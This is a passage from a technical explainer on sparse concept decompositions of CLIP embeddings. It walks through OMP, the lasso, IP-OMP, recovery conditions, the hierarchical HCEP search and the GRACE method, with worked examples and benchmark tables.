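After every refit, the residual is orthogonal to every chosen atom (their dot product is zero). Otherwise, slightly changing an atom's weight would reduce the error, and the weights wouldn't be the least-squares solution. OMP therefore never picks the same atom twice. If the embeddings have 512 dimensions and the atoms span that space, the residual reaches zero after at most 512 rounds.

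An older algorithm, matching pursuit, skips the refit and gives each atom it chooses a weight equal to the atom's dot product with the residual. It can choose the same atom repeatedly, because adding one atom may disturb the fit of earlier ones.

Orthogonality can also be useful in itself. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) applies OMP to the text embedding of a target concept, using a dictionary of distractor concepts. It then keeps the residual, rescaled to length 1, as a cleaned version of the target that is orthogonal to every selected distractor. The residual can still overlap with distractors that OMP did not select. For example, a residual that is orthogonal to "sofa" can have a positive dot product with "couch".

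### The same image by both methods

A small invented example shows how the two methods differ. The space has three dimensions and the dictionary has two atoms:

d(dog) = (1, 0, 0)

d(grass) = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

The image embedding is x = (1.3, 0.4, 0.3), which isn't scaled to length 1 so that the numbers stay simple.

OMP first compares the dot products with x, which are 1.3 for "dog" and 1.1 for "grass". It picks "dog" with a weight of 1.3, which leaves a residual of (0, 0.4, 0.3). The dot product of "grass" with this residual is 0.32, so OMP adds "grass". Refitting both weights requires solving two equations:

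z(dog) + 0.6 z(grass) = 1.3

0.6 z(dog) + z(grass) = 1.1

The solution is 1.0 for "dog" and 0.5 for "grass". The weight of "dog" falls from 1.3 because "grass" now accounts for part of what OMP had assigned to "dog". The reconstruction is (1.3, 0.4, 0) and the residual is (0, 0, 0.3), which neither atom can represent. Matching pursuit, which does not refit the weights, would have kept 1.3 for "dog" and given "grass" 0.32.

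For the lasso, the optimality conditions lead to the same equations with λ subtracted from each right-hand side. As long as both concepts remain in the support,

z(dog) = 1 − 0.625λ

z(grass) = 0.5 − 0.625λ

At λ = 0.1, the weights of "dog" and "grass" are 0.9375 and 0.4375. The weight of "grass" reaches zero at λ = 0.8. Above that value, the weight of "dog" is 1.3 − λ, which reaches zero at λ = 1.3.

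| Method | Dog | Grass | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMP, two concepts | 1.0 | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0.3) |
| Lasso, λ = 0.1 | 0.9375 | 0.4375 | (0.1, 0.05, 0.3) |
| Lasso, λ = 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | (0.4, 0.2, 0.3) |
| Lasso, λ = 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | (0.8, 0.4, 0.3) |

The lasso's residual at λ = 0.1 has a dot product of exactly 0.1 with each atom, as the optimality conditions require. The residual therefore still contains some "dog" and some "grass", which a classifier based on z ignores. The shrinkage also changes the proportions. OMP gives "dog" twice the weight of "grass", while the lasso at λ = 0.4 gives it three times as much.

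SpLiCE rescales its reconstruction to length 1 after fitting, which corrects the length but not the proportions between the weights. At a low penalty, this is enough for zero-shot classification, which depends only on direction. The cosine similarity between x and the reconstruction is 0.976 for the lasso at λ = 0.1 and 0.977 for OMP. The distorted proportions matter more to someone who reads the weights as amounts. One remedy is to keep the concepts the lasso selected and refit their weights by least squares.

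### Concepts as questions

Chattopadhyay and colleagues reached almost the same algorithm as OMP from a theory about asking questions. Donald Geman and Bruno Jedynak introduced information pursuit in 1996, as a method for tracking roads in satellite images. It resembles the game of twenty questions. A player wants to identify an unknown Y, and each turn asks the question Q with the largest

I(Q; Y | answers so far)

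The symbol I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which an answer reduces the uncertainty about Y. Mutual information takes a lot of computation because it depends on the earlier answers, and the number of possible sequences of answers grows exponentially. *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement* (2025) calls this a significant limitation and credits Chattopadhyay and colleagues for replacing the calculation with a linear projection.

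The replacement depends on an unusual choice of questions. An obvious approach would be to treat the image embedding as random and ask for its dot product with each atom. But the most informative first question would then be the same for every image, since nobody would have looked at the image yet. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead draw a random vector Z whose coordinates are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. They then assume that

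- the answer to the question about atom d is d · Z, and
- the unknown quantity Y is x · Z.

Predicting x · Z well for every possible Z requires knowing x, so the useful questions are those whose atoms help reconstruct x.

These assumptions make every quantity Gaussian, and the mutual information then has a simple formula. Before any question, d · Z has variance ‖d‖². Knowing x · Z would reduce this to ‖d‖²(1 − cos²(d, x)). The uncertainty of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so the difference between the two uncertainties is

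I(d · Z; x · Z) = −½ ln(1 − cos²(d, x))

This grows with the absolute cosine similarity between d and x, so the most informative first question is about the best-matching atom, which OMP also selects first. In the dog-and-grass example, the formula gives 1.02 for "dog" and 0.49 for "grass".

For later questions, the earlier answers are already known, and conditioning on them removes everything in x and d that the chosen atoms can reproduce. What remains of x is the residual r. Let d⊥ be what remains of d. The rule is then to choose the atom with the largest

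|d⊥ · r| / (‖d⊥‖ ‖r‖)

OMP chooses the atom with the largest |d · r|. This equals |d⊥ · r|, because r is orthogonal to the part of d that conditioning removed. The length of r is the same for every candidate, so only the division by ‖d⊥‖ can make the two rules choose differently. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the version with this division IP-OMP. It uses the same rule as orthogonal least squares, an existing algorithm that picks the atom leaving the smallest residual after refitting. They also show that the remaining uncertainty about x · Z depends only on the length of r, so stopping when the residual is short also has an information-theoretic interpretation.

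To test whether the division matters, they ran both algorithms on vectors generated from random dictionaries and random sparse codes. Over 1,000 simulations per setting, the two recovered the true code almost equally often. Adding noise did not visibly change the comparison. Charles Soussen and colleagues also proved in 2013 that, for any given support, either both algorithms recover every code on it or neither does.

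But random atoms hardly overlap in a high-dimensional space, and concepts do. The division favours atoms that are similar to those already chosen, because their d⊥ is short. Suppose the example also had an atom d(puppy) = (0.8, −0.48, −0.36), which has a similarity of 0.8 with "dog". After picking "dog", OMP prefers "grass" to "puppy", by 0.32 to 0.30. IP-OMP prefers "puppy", by 1.0 to 0.8, because what remains of "puppy" points exactly away from the residual. Refitting gives

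x = 1.97 d(dog) − 0.83 d(puppy)

The fit is perfect, but it is useless as a description of a dog on grass. A selection rule that is better at reducing the residual can therefore produce a worse explanation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues do mention reports that the division helps to recover codes when atoms are strongly correlated.

### Running IP-OMP on CLIP

IP-OMP runs on an image's CLIP embedding for a fixed number of rounds, and a linear classifier then predicts the class from the resulting sparse code. The user chooses the number of rounds, which is also the length of the explanation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each length. They took their concepts from lists that Oikarinen and colleagues had generated with the language model GPT-3.

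IP-OMP needs no training, but decomposing a large dataset can take hours. On one GPU, computing codes with 10 concepts for the 1.28 million ImageNet training images took about 6 hours, or roughly 0.02 seconds per image. Codes with 50 concepts took about 40 hours, or roughly 0.11 seconds per image. By comparison, training a label-free concept bottleneck model on ImageNet took about 50 hours for a single choice of settings.

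Although IP-OMP is linked to information pursuit, it selects the atoms that best describe the embedding, rather than trying to determine the class or whether the animal has stripes. It will therefore select a concept for a prominent background even if the background doesn't help identify the class. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list this as a limitation because it means they need a separate classifier.

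### Whether weights should be negative

IP-OMP, unlike SpLiCE, allows negative weights. Chattopadhyay and colleagues interpret a negative weight as indicating that the concept is absent. Their code for a photograph of a tiger has positive weights for "black and white striped fur" and "prey animal", and negative ones for "salty flavor" and "witch". They point out that CLIP's training pushes the similarity of mismatched images and texts towards −1. They also observe that the classifier's weights tend to have the same signs as those in the code.

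Bhalla and colleagues object to negative weights because a negative amount of most concepts has no meaning. They want a code to list the concepts that make up an image. Their dictionary is large enough to include both members of pairs such as "day" and "night", so the code doesn't need negative weights to express opposites.

The tiger example supports their side. The photograph contains no witch, but it also lacks thousands of other things in any large vocabulary, and nothing in the code explains why witches are singled out. The algorithm selected the witch atom because subtracting it brought the reconstruction closer to x. CLIP's training doesn't normally make absence appear as a strongly negative match either, since the similarity between images and captions in MSCOCO averages about zero, far from −1. IP-OMP's published steps also don't include centring, so some of its negative weights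 may correct for the modality gap instead of describing the picture.

Allowing negative weights can be reasonable when the code is used only for classification. Knowing that an animal lacks stripes helps tell a horse from a zebra, and a linear classifier can use that information wherever it appears in the code. Negative weights also improved SpLiCE's reconstructions slightly. After centring, a weight of zero corresponds roughly to an average photograph, so a negative weight could mean that a concept is less present than usual.

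Bhalla and colleagues also asked people to compare explanations. Participants saw 20 ImageNet photographs that the models had classified correctly, each with the six most important concepts from each of two methods, and rated the explanations from 1 to 5. They rated SpLiCE's concepts significantly higher than IP-OMP's for relevance to the image and informativeness. SpLiCE and IP-OMP also differ in vocabulary, centring and algorithm, so we can't tell from this study how much of the preference is due to the signs.

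Both approaches can easily enforce non-negative weights. ADMM does this in the second update by taking the maximum with zero. OMP must choose the atom with the largest positive dot product instead of the largest absolute value, and refit with non-negative least squares. In the example with "puppy", both OMP and IP-OMP would then choose "grass" second, because the dot product of "puppy" with the residual is negative.

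### When the algorithms find the right concepts

Suppose that an embedding really is a sum of k atoms. Whether OMP or the lasso finds those atoms depends on how similar the atoms in the dictionary are to one another. The simplest measure of this is the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms. Tropp proved that OMP recovers every exact sum of k atoms if

k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

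The same condition is sufficient for basis pursuit, which minimises ‖z‖₁ among the codes that fit x exactly. The lasso approaches basis pursuit as λ goes to zero.

The bound for OMP follows from comparing the atoms' dot products with x. Let the largest weight in the sum be 1. The atom with that weight has a dot product with x of at least 1 − (k − 1)μ, because each of the other k − 1 atoms can cancel at most μ. An atom outside the sum has a dot product of at most kμ. OMP therefore chooses a correct atom first if 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which rearranges to the condition above. After a correct choice, the residual is still a sum of the same k atoms, so the same argument applies in every round.

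| Coherence μ | (1 + 1/μ) / 2 | Largest guaranteed k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.21 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.17 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 10.5 | 10 |

SpLiCE's pruning allows similarities of up to 0.9, and at that coherence the guarantee covers only one concept. The changes that Bhalla and colleagues measured for antonyms and negations suggest that centring reduces a similarity of 0.9 to about 0.7, at which the guarantee still covers only one. Covering two concepts would require a coherence below 1/3, and covering ten would require one below 0.053.

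Stricter pruning couldn't solve the problem for a vocabulary of this size. Tropp gives a lower limit on the coherence of any dictionary, which is 0.043 for 15,000 atoms in 512 dimensions. Even if the atoms were spread out as evenly as that limit allows, the guarantee would cover at most 12 concepts, while Bhalla and colleagues recommend using 10 to 30.

The coherence guarantee therefore cannot explain why sparse codes of CLIP embeddings look sensible, but it is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that the codes are wrong either. For example, the dog-and-grass dictionary has a coherence of 0.6, which guarantees recovery of only one concept, yet OMP found both.

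OMP and the lasso can both select a wrong atom if it is similar to the correct ones. Let x be d(dog) + d(grass) = (1.6, 0.8, 0), and add a third atom, d(dog park) = (0.88, 0.44, 0.18), which has a similarity of 0.88 with each of the others. The dot products with x are 1.6 for "dog", 1.6 for "grass" and 1.76 for "dog park". OMP picks "dog park" first, so it can't find the correct pair in two rounds. At λ = 0.1, the lasso gives "dog" and "grass" weights of 0.77 each, but it also gives "dog park" a weight of 0.31. This weight approaches zero only as λ does.

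Both methods fail to achieve the exact recovery described in the theorem. The error might not matter to a reader, since "dog park" alone reproduces 97% of the squared length of x and fairly describes a dog on grass. But "dog park" also suggests a fence and other dogs, which nothing in x supports. An explanation can be useful without exact recovery, though errors like this one can still mislead.

### Weaker guarantees

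Tropp's more precise condition depends on the concepts in the image instead of the worst pair in the dictionary. To check it, we fit each atom outside the true support by least squares with the atoms in the support, then add up the absolute weights. If the total is below 1 for every outside atom, both OMP and basis pursuit find the true code. For "dog park", the weights are 0.55 on "dog" and 0.55 on "grass", a total of 1.1, so the condition fails.

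A dictionary can contain near-synonyms and still pass this test, as long as they don't interfere with the concepts in the image. Two-word phrases can cause it to fail, however, because they often resemble a mixture of their words. If two words have unrelated atoms, a phrase built from them passes only if its similarity to their average is below about 0.71, but SpLiCE removes such phrases only when that similarity is above 0.9. A picture whose true concepts are "red" and "umbrella" could therefore fail the test because of the atom for "red umbrella".

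Tropp also replaces the coherence with a cumulative version, the largest total similarity between one atom and any m others. This helps when a dictionary has a few similar pairs and is otherwise well spread out. In one of his examples, ordinary coherence guarantees recovery of only two atoms, while the cumulative version guarantees recovery of any number. The cumulative version doesn't help at a coherence of 0.9, because the condition for two concepts requires two of these totals to add up to less than 1, and each is at least 0.9.

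*Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS* (2014) proves that a weaker coherence condition is enough for recovery when the weights decay from large to small, even with limited noise. That fits concept codes, in which a few weights usually dominate. But the coherence that the weaker condition allows is still well below 0.9. Even if one of two concepts is so dominant that OMP is sure to find it first, OMP must then pick the remaining atom over the wrong ones. The right atom has a match of at least 1 − μ², and a wrong one can reach μ + μ², so success is guaranteed only if μ < 0.5. The paper also shows that, without noise, its conditions are the best possible based on coherence alone.

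Average-case results allow a small chance of failure. *Sparse Approximation and Recovery by Greedy Algorithms* proves that OMP recovers randomly generated sparse codes exactly, with high probability, in slightly more rounds than there are atoms in the code. This is closer to how OMP usually performs in practice, and it agrees with the simulations of Chattopadhyay and colleagues. But the concepts in a photograph aren't random. Dogs often appear with leads and grass, and the atoms for things that occur together are often similar. The random model therefore leaves out many of the cases in which OMP is most likely to select the wrong atom.

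Real embeddings aren't exact sums of a few atoms either. For such inputs, Tropp shows that OMP's error with k atoms is at most √(1 + 6k) times the smallest possible error, provided that k is no more than 1/(3μ). For ten concepts, the factor is 7.8, and Tropp regards the bound as a qualitative result. At a coherence μ of 0.9, the condition doesn't hold even for k = 1.

The length of r measures how well a code fits and is available for every image, so in practice no theorem is needed to assess the fit. It is harder to check whether the code has the right concepts, since two different supports can leave residuals of almost the same length. One way to narrow the choice is to rule out combinations of concepts that make no sense together, as Nguyen and colleagues do by searching only for concepts that form a path down a tree.

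## Adding a concept hierarchy or a learned mapping

A code from OMP or the lasso can have two kinds of error that a better solver wouldn't fix. It can include both "animal" and "vehicle" for one object, because a flat dictionary doesn't encode that the two rarely apply to the same thing. It can also describe two similar images with different concepts, because the algorithm fits each image separately.

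Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the first fault with a photograph of a plow. They ran plain OMP with a dictionary in which each atom represents what separates a narrower category from a broader one. A classifier correctly predicted "plow" from the resulting code, but the code makes a poor explanation because little in it applies to a plow. Its concepts include what distinguishes a snowmobile from other tracked vehicles, a typewriter keyboard from other devices, and a shovel from other hand tools.

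The second fault is that similar images can get different codes. For example, if a dictionary contains the near-synonyms "umbrella" and "red umbrella", one street scene may get the first and a nearly identical scene the second. Each code is a reasonable description, but comparing them would suggest that the pictures differ. Peirone and colleagues add that fitting images one at a time may encourage shortcuts, because the solver only has to find some combination of atoms that works for that image.

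### Atoms for the steps down a tree

Nguyen and colleagues' Hierarchical Concept Embedding and Pursuit (HCEP) addresses the first fault by arranging the concepts in a tree. The leaves are the classes, and the nodes above them are broader categories. For example, a path from the root might run through animal and mammal to cat.

Let a(i) be the embedding of category i. HCEP doesn't use these embeddings as atoms. The atom for each category is the difference between its embedding and that of its parent:

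d(i) = a(i) − a(parent of i)

The root's embedding is zero by definition, so the atom for a top-level category such as "animal" is the category's own embedding. If the parent is "bear" and the child is "polar bear", the atom should represent what distinguishes a polar bear from other bears, such as being white.

Adding up the atoms along a path gives back the embedding of the category at its end, because everything in between cancels:

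a(cat) = a(animal) + [a(mammal) − a(animal)] + [a(cat) − a(mammal)]

This is a telescoping sum. Nguyen and colleagues then assume that the embedding of a cat photograph is a(cat) plus a little noise. Under that assumption, x = Dz + r holds, where z has a weight of 1 on each of the three atoms and zero everywhere else, and the residual r is the noise.

Using differences as atoms prevents a trivial answer. If a(cat) itself were an atom, the shortest code for a cat picture would be "cat" with a weight of 1, which explains nothing. With difference atoms, the code also has to include the atoms for "animal" and "mammal".

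### The geometric conditions

For this to work, the positions of the category embeddings have to reflect the tree. Nguyen and colleagues set out two kinds of condition.

The first condition concerns clustering. Each category's embedding has a cone around it, wide enough to include all of the category's descendants. The cones of two siblings, such as "mammal" and "bird", must not overlap, so if the cones at that level have half-angle θ, the angle between the siblings must be more than 2θ. This keeps the branches separate, because a category in both cones would be within θ of each sibling, which is possible only if the siblings are at most 2θ apart.

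Such an arrangement always exists if each cone's half-angle is less than half of its parent's and at most 1/b of it, where b is the number of children. WordNet, the database of word meanings behind ImageNet's classes, has nodes with up to 25 children. Applying the rule with b = 25 to a cone of 85° gives 3.4° one level down and 0.14° two levels down. The rule is stricter than necessary because it assumes that all the child cones must fit side by side in a plane, and an embedding space has far more room. But the angles still shrink with depth, which Nguyen and colleagues regard as an inherent limitation of ordinary Euclidean space.

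The second condition, which they take from work by Kiho Park and colleagues on language models, is that each atom is orthogonal to the parent's embedding:

[a(cat) − a(mammal)] · a(mammal) = 0

Making an object more mammal-like shouldn't change whether it is more likely to be a cat or a dog. In the ideal case, the differences between a parent and its b children also form a regular simplex, which is a triangle for three children and a tetrahedron for four. A child at depth l has to satisfy one orthogonality equation for each of its l + 1 ancestors, and the simplex needs another b − 1 dimensions, so a tree of depth L needs about L + b dimensions. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that WordNet needs 37, far fewer than the 768 in their CLIP embeddings.

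They also checked whether CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet satisfy the conditions. On average, 4.25% of the categories outside a category's branch fell inside its cone, but the median was zero, so the overlaps were concentrated in a minority of categories. The angles between atoms and parents were close to 90°, while those between random pairs of categories were clearly different.

The clustering result is fairly good evidence that CLIP places related classes close together. The orthogonality result is much weaker evidence, because it follows largely from how the embeddings were computed. Each leaf is the average of a class's image embeddings, and each parent is the average of its children. The differences between the children and their parent therefore add up to zero, and so do the dot products of those differences with the parent. If a parent has two children whose embeddings have the same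 length, each difference is exactly orthogonal to the parent, whatever the children depict. A parent made by averaging "cat" and "truck" would pass the test about as well as "mammal" does. A tree with randomly grouped classes would have been a better baseline than random pairs.

### A search that can only go down

The telescoping sum shows that a correct code exists. To find it, HCEP uses a version of OMP called hierarchical beam OMP. It keeps up to B partial explanations, called hypotheses, each of which is a path from the root to some node. The search starts at the root with an empty code and r = x, and then repeats these steps:

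1. For each hypothesis, take only the children of the last node on its path.
2. Compute the absolute cosine similarity between each child's atom and the hypothesis's residual, and keep the B best children.
3. For each of these, add the atom to the support, refit all the weights on the path by least squares, and compute the new residual.
4. Pool the extended hypotheses from all paths and keep the B with the shortest residuals.

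The search ends when any hypothesis has a short enough residual or after a fixed number of steps. The hypothesis with the shortest residual then becomes the code. A hypothesis that reaches a leaf during the search stays as it is.

The restriction in the first step prevents the search from selecting both "animal" and "vehicle", since no path contains both. It also reduces the number of comparisons. In a tree with three children per node and seven levels, a search with B = 1 compares 3 atoms per level, or 21 in total. OMP would compare all of the roughly 3,280 atoms in each of seven rounds. A larger B requires more comparisons but protects against early mistakes. If "object" scores slightly higher than "animal" at the top of the tree, a search with B = 1 can never reach "cat", but a wider beam still can because it also keeps the path through "animal".

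Nguyen and colleagues support the restriction with Tropp's exact recovery condition. The condition holds if, when each atom outside the true support is approximated by least squares from the atoms inside it, the absolute values of the coefficients sum to less than one. Removing candidates can only make this condition easier to meet. In the earlier example, the atom "dog park" prevented OMP from finding "dog" and "grass". If "dog park" had been on another branch, the search would never have compared it with those two atoms. However, the theorem assumes that the search has followed the correct path so far, so it doesn't guarantee a correct choice between "animal" and "vehicle", on which all later choices depend.

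The published steps also have a problem with nodes that have exactly two children. Suppose that the embeddings are a(cat) = (1, 0.2) and a(dog) = (1, −0.2), so their parent is the average, a(mammal) = (1, 0). The two atoms are then

d(cat) = (0, 0.2)

d(dog) = (0, −0.2)

The vectors d(cat) and d(dog) are exact opposites, so their absolute similarities to any residual are equal. An image embedding of (1, 0.2) equals a(mammal) + d(cat), but it also equals a(mammal) − d(dog), and the algorithm can't distinguish between them. A linear classifier can handle this because a negative weight on "dog" is as informative as a positive weight on "cat". But if the algorithm selects "dog", a reader would see the wrong animal in the explanation. Accepting only positive dot products and positive weights would fix this, which is another argument for SpLiCE's position on signs.

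### Tests on generated and real images

Nguyen and colleagues first tested the search on artificial data that satisfy their assumptions. They built a tree with branching factor 3, depth 7 and 2,187 leaves in a space of 50 dimensions, well above the 10 that their condition requires. They generated five vectors for each leaf, 10,935 in all, by adding noise to the leaf's embedding. They then measured support precision, the share of concepts in the code that belong to the true path, and support recall, the share of concepts on the true path that appear in the code.

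The hierarchical search had consistently higher precision and recall than OMP. The test was hard because the cones became very narrow, starting at 85° and shrinking by a factor of 0.4 per level to about a third of a degree after six reductions. But the low noise made the task easier. The noise had a variance of 0.00001 per coordinate, so its typical length was about 0.02, while every embedding had a length of at least 0.8. The experiment confirms that the algorithm finds paths when the data consist of paths and are almost free of noise.

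The real datasets were CIFAR-100, ImageNette (a small subset of ImageNet with ten easily recognised classes) and ImageNet itself. WordNet supplied the tree for the last two. For CIFAR-100, a language model organised the 100 class names into a tree. Each method produced its code, and a linear classifier predicted the class from it. The alternatives were

- OMP on the same difference atoms,
- a concept bottleneck model trained on labels for the concepts, and
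- a hierarchical nearest-neighbour method, which goes down the tree by choosing the most similar child at each level.

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, HCEP had the highest support precision and recall. Its accuracy was comparable to that of the other methods once the number of concepts allowed in the code reached the depth of the tree, which is five for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNette. Nguyen and colleagues plot these results as curves without stating the values.

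An earlier version of the paper includes a table of the ImageNet results. In the table below, "12" means 12 training images per class, "all" means the full training set, and every figure is a percentage. The sparsity level was 14.

| Method | Accuracy, 12 | Accuracy, all | Precision, 12 | Precision, all | Recall, 12 | Recall, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCEP | 52.1 | 65.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 71.8 | 71.1 |
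| OMP | 45.8 | 70.7 | 15.6 | 17.5 | 36.6 | 41.0 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 24.7 | 78.5 | 30.5 | 45.6 | 60.0 | 97.3 |
| Hierarchical nearest neighbour | 28.1 | 15.7 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 44.1 | 28.7 |

With 12 images per class, HCEP was the best method on all three measures. It remained the most accurate at 25 images (57.3% against 52.9% for OMP) and at 50 (61.3% against 57.4%). With the full training set, OMP and the bottleneck model were both more accurate than HCEP, and the bottleneck model found nearly all the concepts on the true path, but also included many others. The tree therefore works like prior knowledge, which helps most when data are scarce. A flat code can use any atoms that describe the image, and a classifier with over a million examples can learn what those combinations mean.

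The precision gap between HCEP and OMP overstates HCEP's advantage. The ratio of a code's recall to its precision equals the ratio of its length to the true path's length. If OMP always used all 14 concepts, its recall and precision imply that the true paths had only about six nodes, so its precision could not have exceeded about 43%. HCEP stops when it reaches a leaf, and its codes were about as long as the true paths. Recall is the fairer comparison. HCEP found about twice as much of the true path as OMP, even though OMP used more than twice as many concepts.

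Hierarchical nearest neighbour and HCEP both produce only paths, so comparing them shows what the rest of HCEP's search adds. Nearest neighbour follows one child at each level and gives each node on the path a weight of 0 or 1, while HCEP keeps up to 32 hypotheses on ImageNet and fits the weights. Widening the beam from 1 to 32 improved precision and increased running time only modestly, because a GPU can process the hypotheses in parallel. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, another vision-language model, gave similar gains in precision and recall with 12 images per class.

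### What a path can explain

Support precision and recall compare a code's concepts with the true path, which comes from the class label rather than from what is visible in the image. Every cat image therefore has the same correct explanation, whatever the cat's color or surroundings. A code that reaches the right leaf has also classified the image correctly, so these scores largely measure how well the search classifies. The explanation lists the broader categories that contain the predicted class, which could be looked up in WordNet after the prediction.

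A path is still useful when the prediction is wrong. If a model labels a wolf as a husky, a reader can see from the path that the model was right down to "dog-like animal" and went wrong at the last step, which neither a bare label nor a flat code can show.

A single path also describes only one object. A photograph of a cat in a car should be described as both "animal" and "vehicle", but Nguyen and colleagues treat that combination as an inconsistency, which it is only when the photograph shows a single object. HCEP assumes that the image belongs to one leaf, so everything else must go into the residual or distort the weights along the path. The researchers suggest that an unusually large residual could flag images that fit badly. They also propose replacing the strict rule with a penalty that merely discourages combinations that break the hierarchy.

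The quality of the tree also matters, because an incoherent tree leads to incoherent explanations. Curated hierarchies exist for some specialised fields, such as RadLex for radiology and iNaturalist for species. Elsewhere, users have to rely on a language model to build one, as the researchers did for CIFAR-100.

### Atoms made from pictures

HCEP builds its atoms by averaging the image embeddings of labelled classes, without using CLIP's text encoder. The atoms therefore lie in the same region of the space as the images, so there is no modality gap to correct. Averaging also needs few examples. With 12 images per class, HCEP only has to estimate where each class is, while a concept bottleneck model has to train a predictor for every concept. Nguyen and colleagues explain the results with few images this way.

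HCEP requires labelled images of every class, and users can't add a concept by typing it. It can only include differences between categories in its tree, whereas SpLiCE can include "lilac flowers" or "macro shot" because anyone can embed a phrase.

A difference between two averages also contains everything that differs between the two sets of photographs. People usually photograph polar bears on snow and ice, and brown bears in forests and rivers, so the atom for "polar bear" probably contains some snow as well as white fur, and the code cannot separate them. This is a serious drawback for a classifier that is supposed to ignore backgrounds.

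The atoms' labels, such as "bear → polar bear", don't describe anything visible. To get visual descriptions, the researchers asked GPT-5 to write phrases describing how each child differs from its parent, and embedded the phrases with CLIP. For each atom, they found the ten most similar phrases in the whole collection and asked GPT-5 to summarise them. For the polar bear, the ten included "Thick white winter fur coat" and "Matte white texture", but also "White cue ball". The summary was "thick matte white fur blending with snow".

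None of the ten phrases mentions snow. GPT-5 probably added it because the prompt included the names of the parent and the child, which indicated that the phrase was meant to describe a polar bear. The addition may well be accurate, given where polar bears live, but it shows that a description written afterwards can combine information about the animal from the language model with what is in the atom.

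### GRACE trains one mapping for all images

Peirone and colleagues deal with the second fault. Their method, GRACE, keeps a vocabulary of words with text embeddings but doesn't solve a new fitting problem for each image. It trains a single function that turns any embedding into concept weights. Applying it to a new image takes four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity s(j) between x and the atom of each concept j.
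2. Pass x through a small neural network that outputs a gate g(j) between 0 and 1 for each concept, and multiply the similarity by the gate.
3. Turn the results into weights with a softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1:
 z(j) = exp(g(j)s(j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(g(k)s(k)/τ)
4. Rebuild the embedding as QDz, where Q is a learned orthogonal matrix.

The equation from the flat methods thus becomes x = QDz + r, where Q is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Q is meant to move the text embeddings to where the image embeddings are. In the idealised example of the cat, the image and the word had the same content but different shared components, m(image) and m(text). A rotation that turns m(text) into m(image) and leaves the content alone would make the two match exactly. SpLiCE achieves the same match by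 subtracting the means. The softmax also helps because its weights add up to 1, so the weighted sum of the atoms contains the same amount of m(text) as each atom does.

The gate counteracts the effect of synonyms on the similarities. The researchers grouped a vocabulary of 15,000 concepts into 120 clusters of related words. The 25 strongest concepts for an ImageNet class came from a median of 16 clusters with the gate and 9 without it, so the gate makes a list of the same length more varied.

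### Preserving similarities between images

SpLiCE minimises the distance between each embedding and its reconstruction. Peirone and colleagues argue that this objective is too strict, because text embeddings have a different geometry from image embeddings and can't fully reproduce them. They train GRACE on batches of images with two looser objectives.

The first is that each reconstruction should be closer to its own original than to the other originals in the batch. This is the same multiple-choice loss that CLIP uses for images and captions. The second is that the similarity between any two reconstructions should equal the similarity between the two originals. If X holds the originals as rows of length 1, and X̂ holds the reconstructions, the second goal adds the squared differences between two tables of similarities:

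‖X̂X̂ᵀ − XXᵀ‖²

Neither goal would be enough alone. The second doesn't depend on Q, because applying the same rotation to every reconstruction leaves their similarities unchanged, so it can only train the gate's selection of concepts. The first goal trains Q, which determines where the reconstructions lie.

One further term pushes most weights in each code toward zero. Another makes codes similar for images from the same category and dissimilar for images from different categories. This second term requires labels. The researchers used ImageNet's classes for the image experiments and the type of activity, such as cooking or sport, for the video experiments.

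Despite the first of these terms, GRACE's codes are only approximately sparse. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so every concept gets a nonzero weight, and the small weights can add up to a large share of the total. Peirone and colleagues set τ to 0.05 and used 2,139 concepts in one vocabulary. With these settings, if the gate left a single concept at 0.3 and set the others to zero, that concept would get only about 16% of the total weight. In practice, the 50 largest weights held 73% of the total with this vocabulary. A reader who looks at only the top 10 concepts will therefore miss much more than with SpLiCE, which sets most weights to exactly zero.

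### GRACE against SpLiCE

Most of the comparisons use video. ConVisBench contains 610 pairs of videos that people rated for similarity on five aspects. Peirone and colleagues measured how similar the two videos' codes were in each pair, then calculated the rank correlation between those similarities and the human ratings. A score of 100 would mean that both put the pairs in the same order.

| Aspect | GRACE | SpLiCE |
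|---|---|---|
| Main action | 54.0 | 51.3 |
| Main subjects | 60.9 | 47.7 |
| Main objects | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| Location | 56.3 | 43.7 |
| Order of actions | 51.6 | 49.5 |
| Average | 56.3 | 50.9 |

GRACE's average is 5.4 points higher, a relative improvement of 10.6%. Most of the gain comes from subjects and locations, while SpLiCE does better on objects. This pattern fits the idea that training across many videos makes codes more consistent. The labels may also have helped, since the activity in a video often indicates where it takes place.

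The result depends on the vocabulary and on how the similarity is computed. With a smaller vocabulary of 700 concepts, GRACE's average was 51.0, about the same as SpLiCE's score in the table. Peirone and colleagues also compared the reconstructed embedding of one video with the caption of the other. With this method, SpLiCE scored 44.7, GRACE 41.5, and the original embeddings 51.7. The claim that GRACE outperforms the original model on this benchmark is based on video-to-video similarity for GRACE's codes but video-to-caption similarity for the original embeddings, so part of the difference could come from the scoring.

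The other tests measure how well the reconstructed embeddings replace the originals. EgoMCQ has 39,000 questions, each of which involves choosing the one clip out of five that matches a description. Charades-Ego involves identifying the actions in a video. The tests on still images include ImageNet classification and finding the right caption for each photograph in Flickr30k. Agreement, which the researchers call faithfulness, is how closely predictions from the reconstructed embedding match those from the original.

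| Test | Original score | GRACE score | SpLiCE score | GRACE agreement | SpLiCE agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoMCQ, clips from different videos | 84.9 | 81.4 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 70.4 |
| Charades-Ego | 31.3 | 26.0 | 26.9 | 35.2 | 29.7 |
| ImageNet | 61.9 | 48.0 | 42.9 | 60.2 | 51.3 |
| Flickr30k, image to caption | 67.2 | 48.5 | 36.4 | 55.2 | 40.3 |

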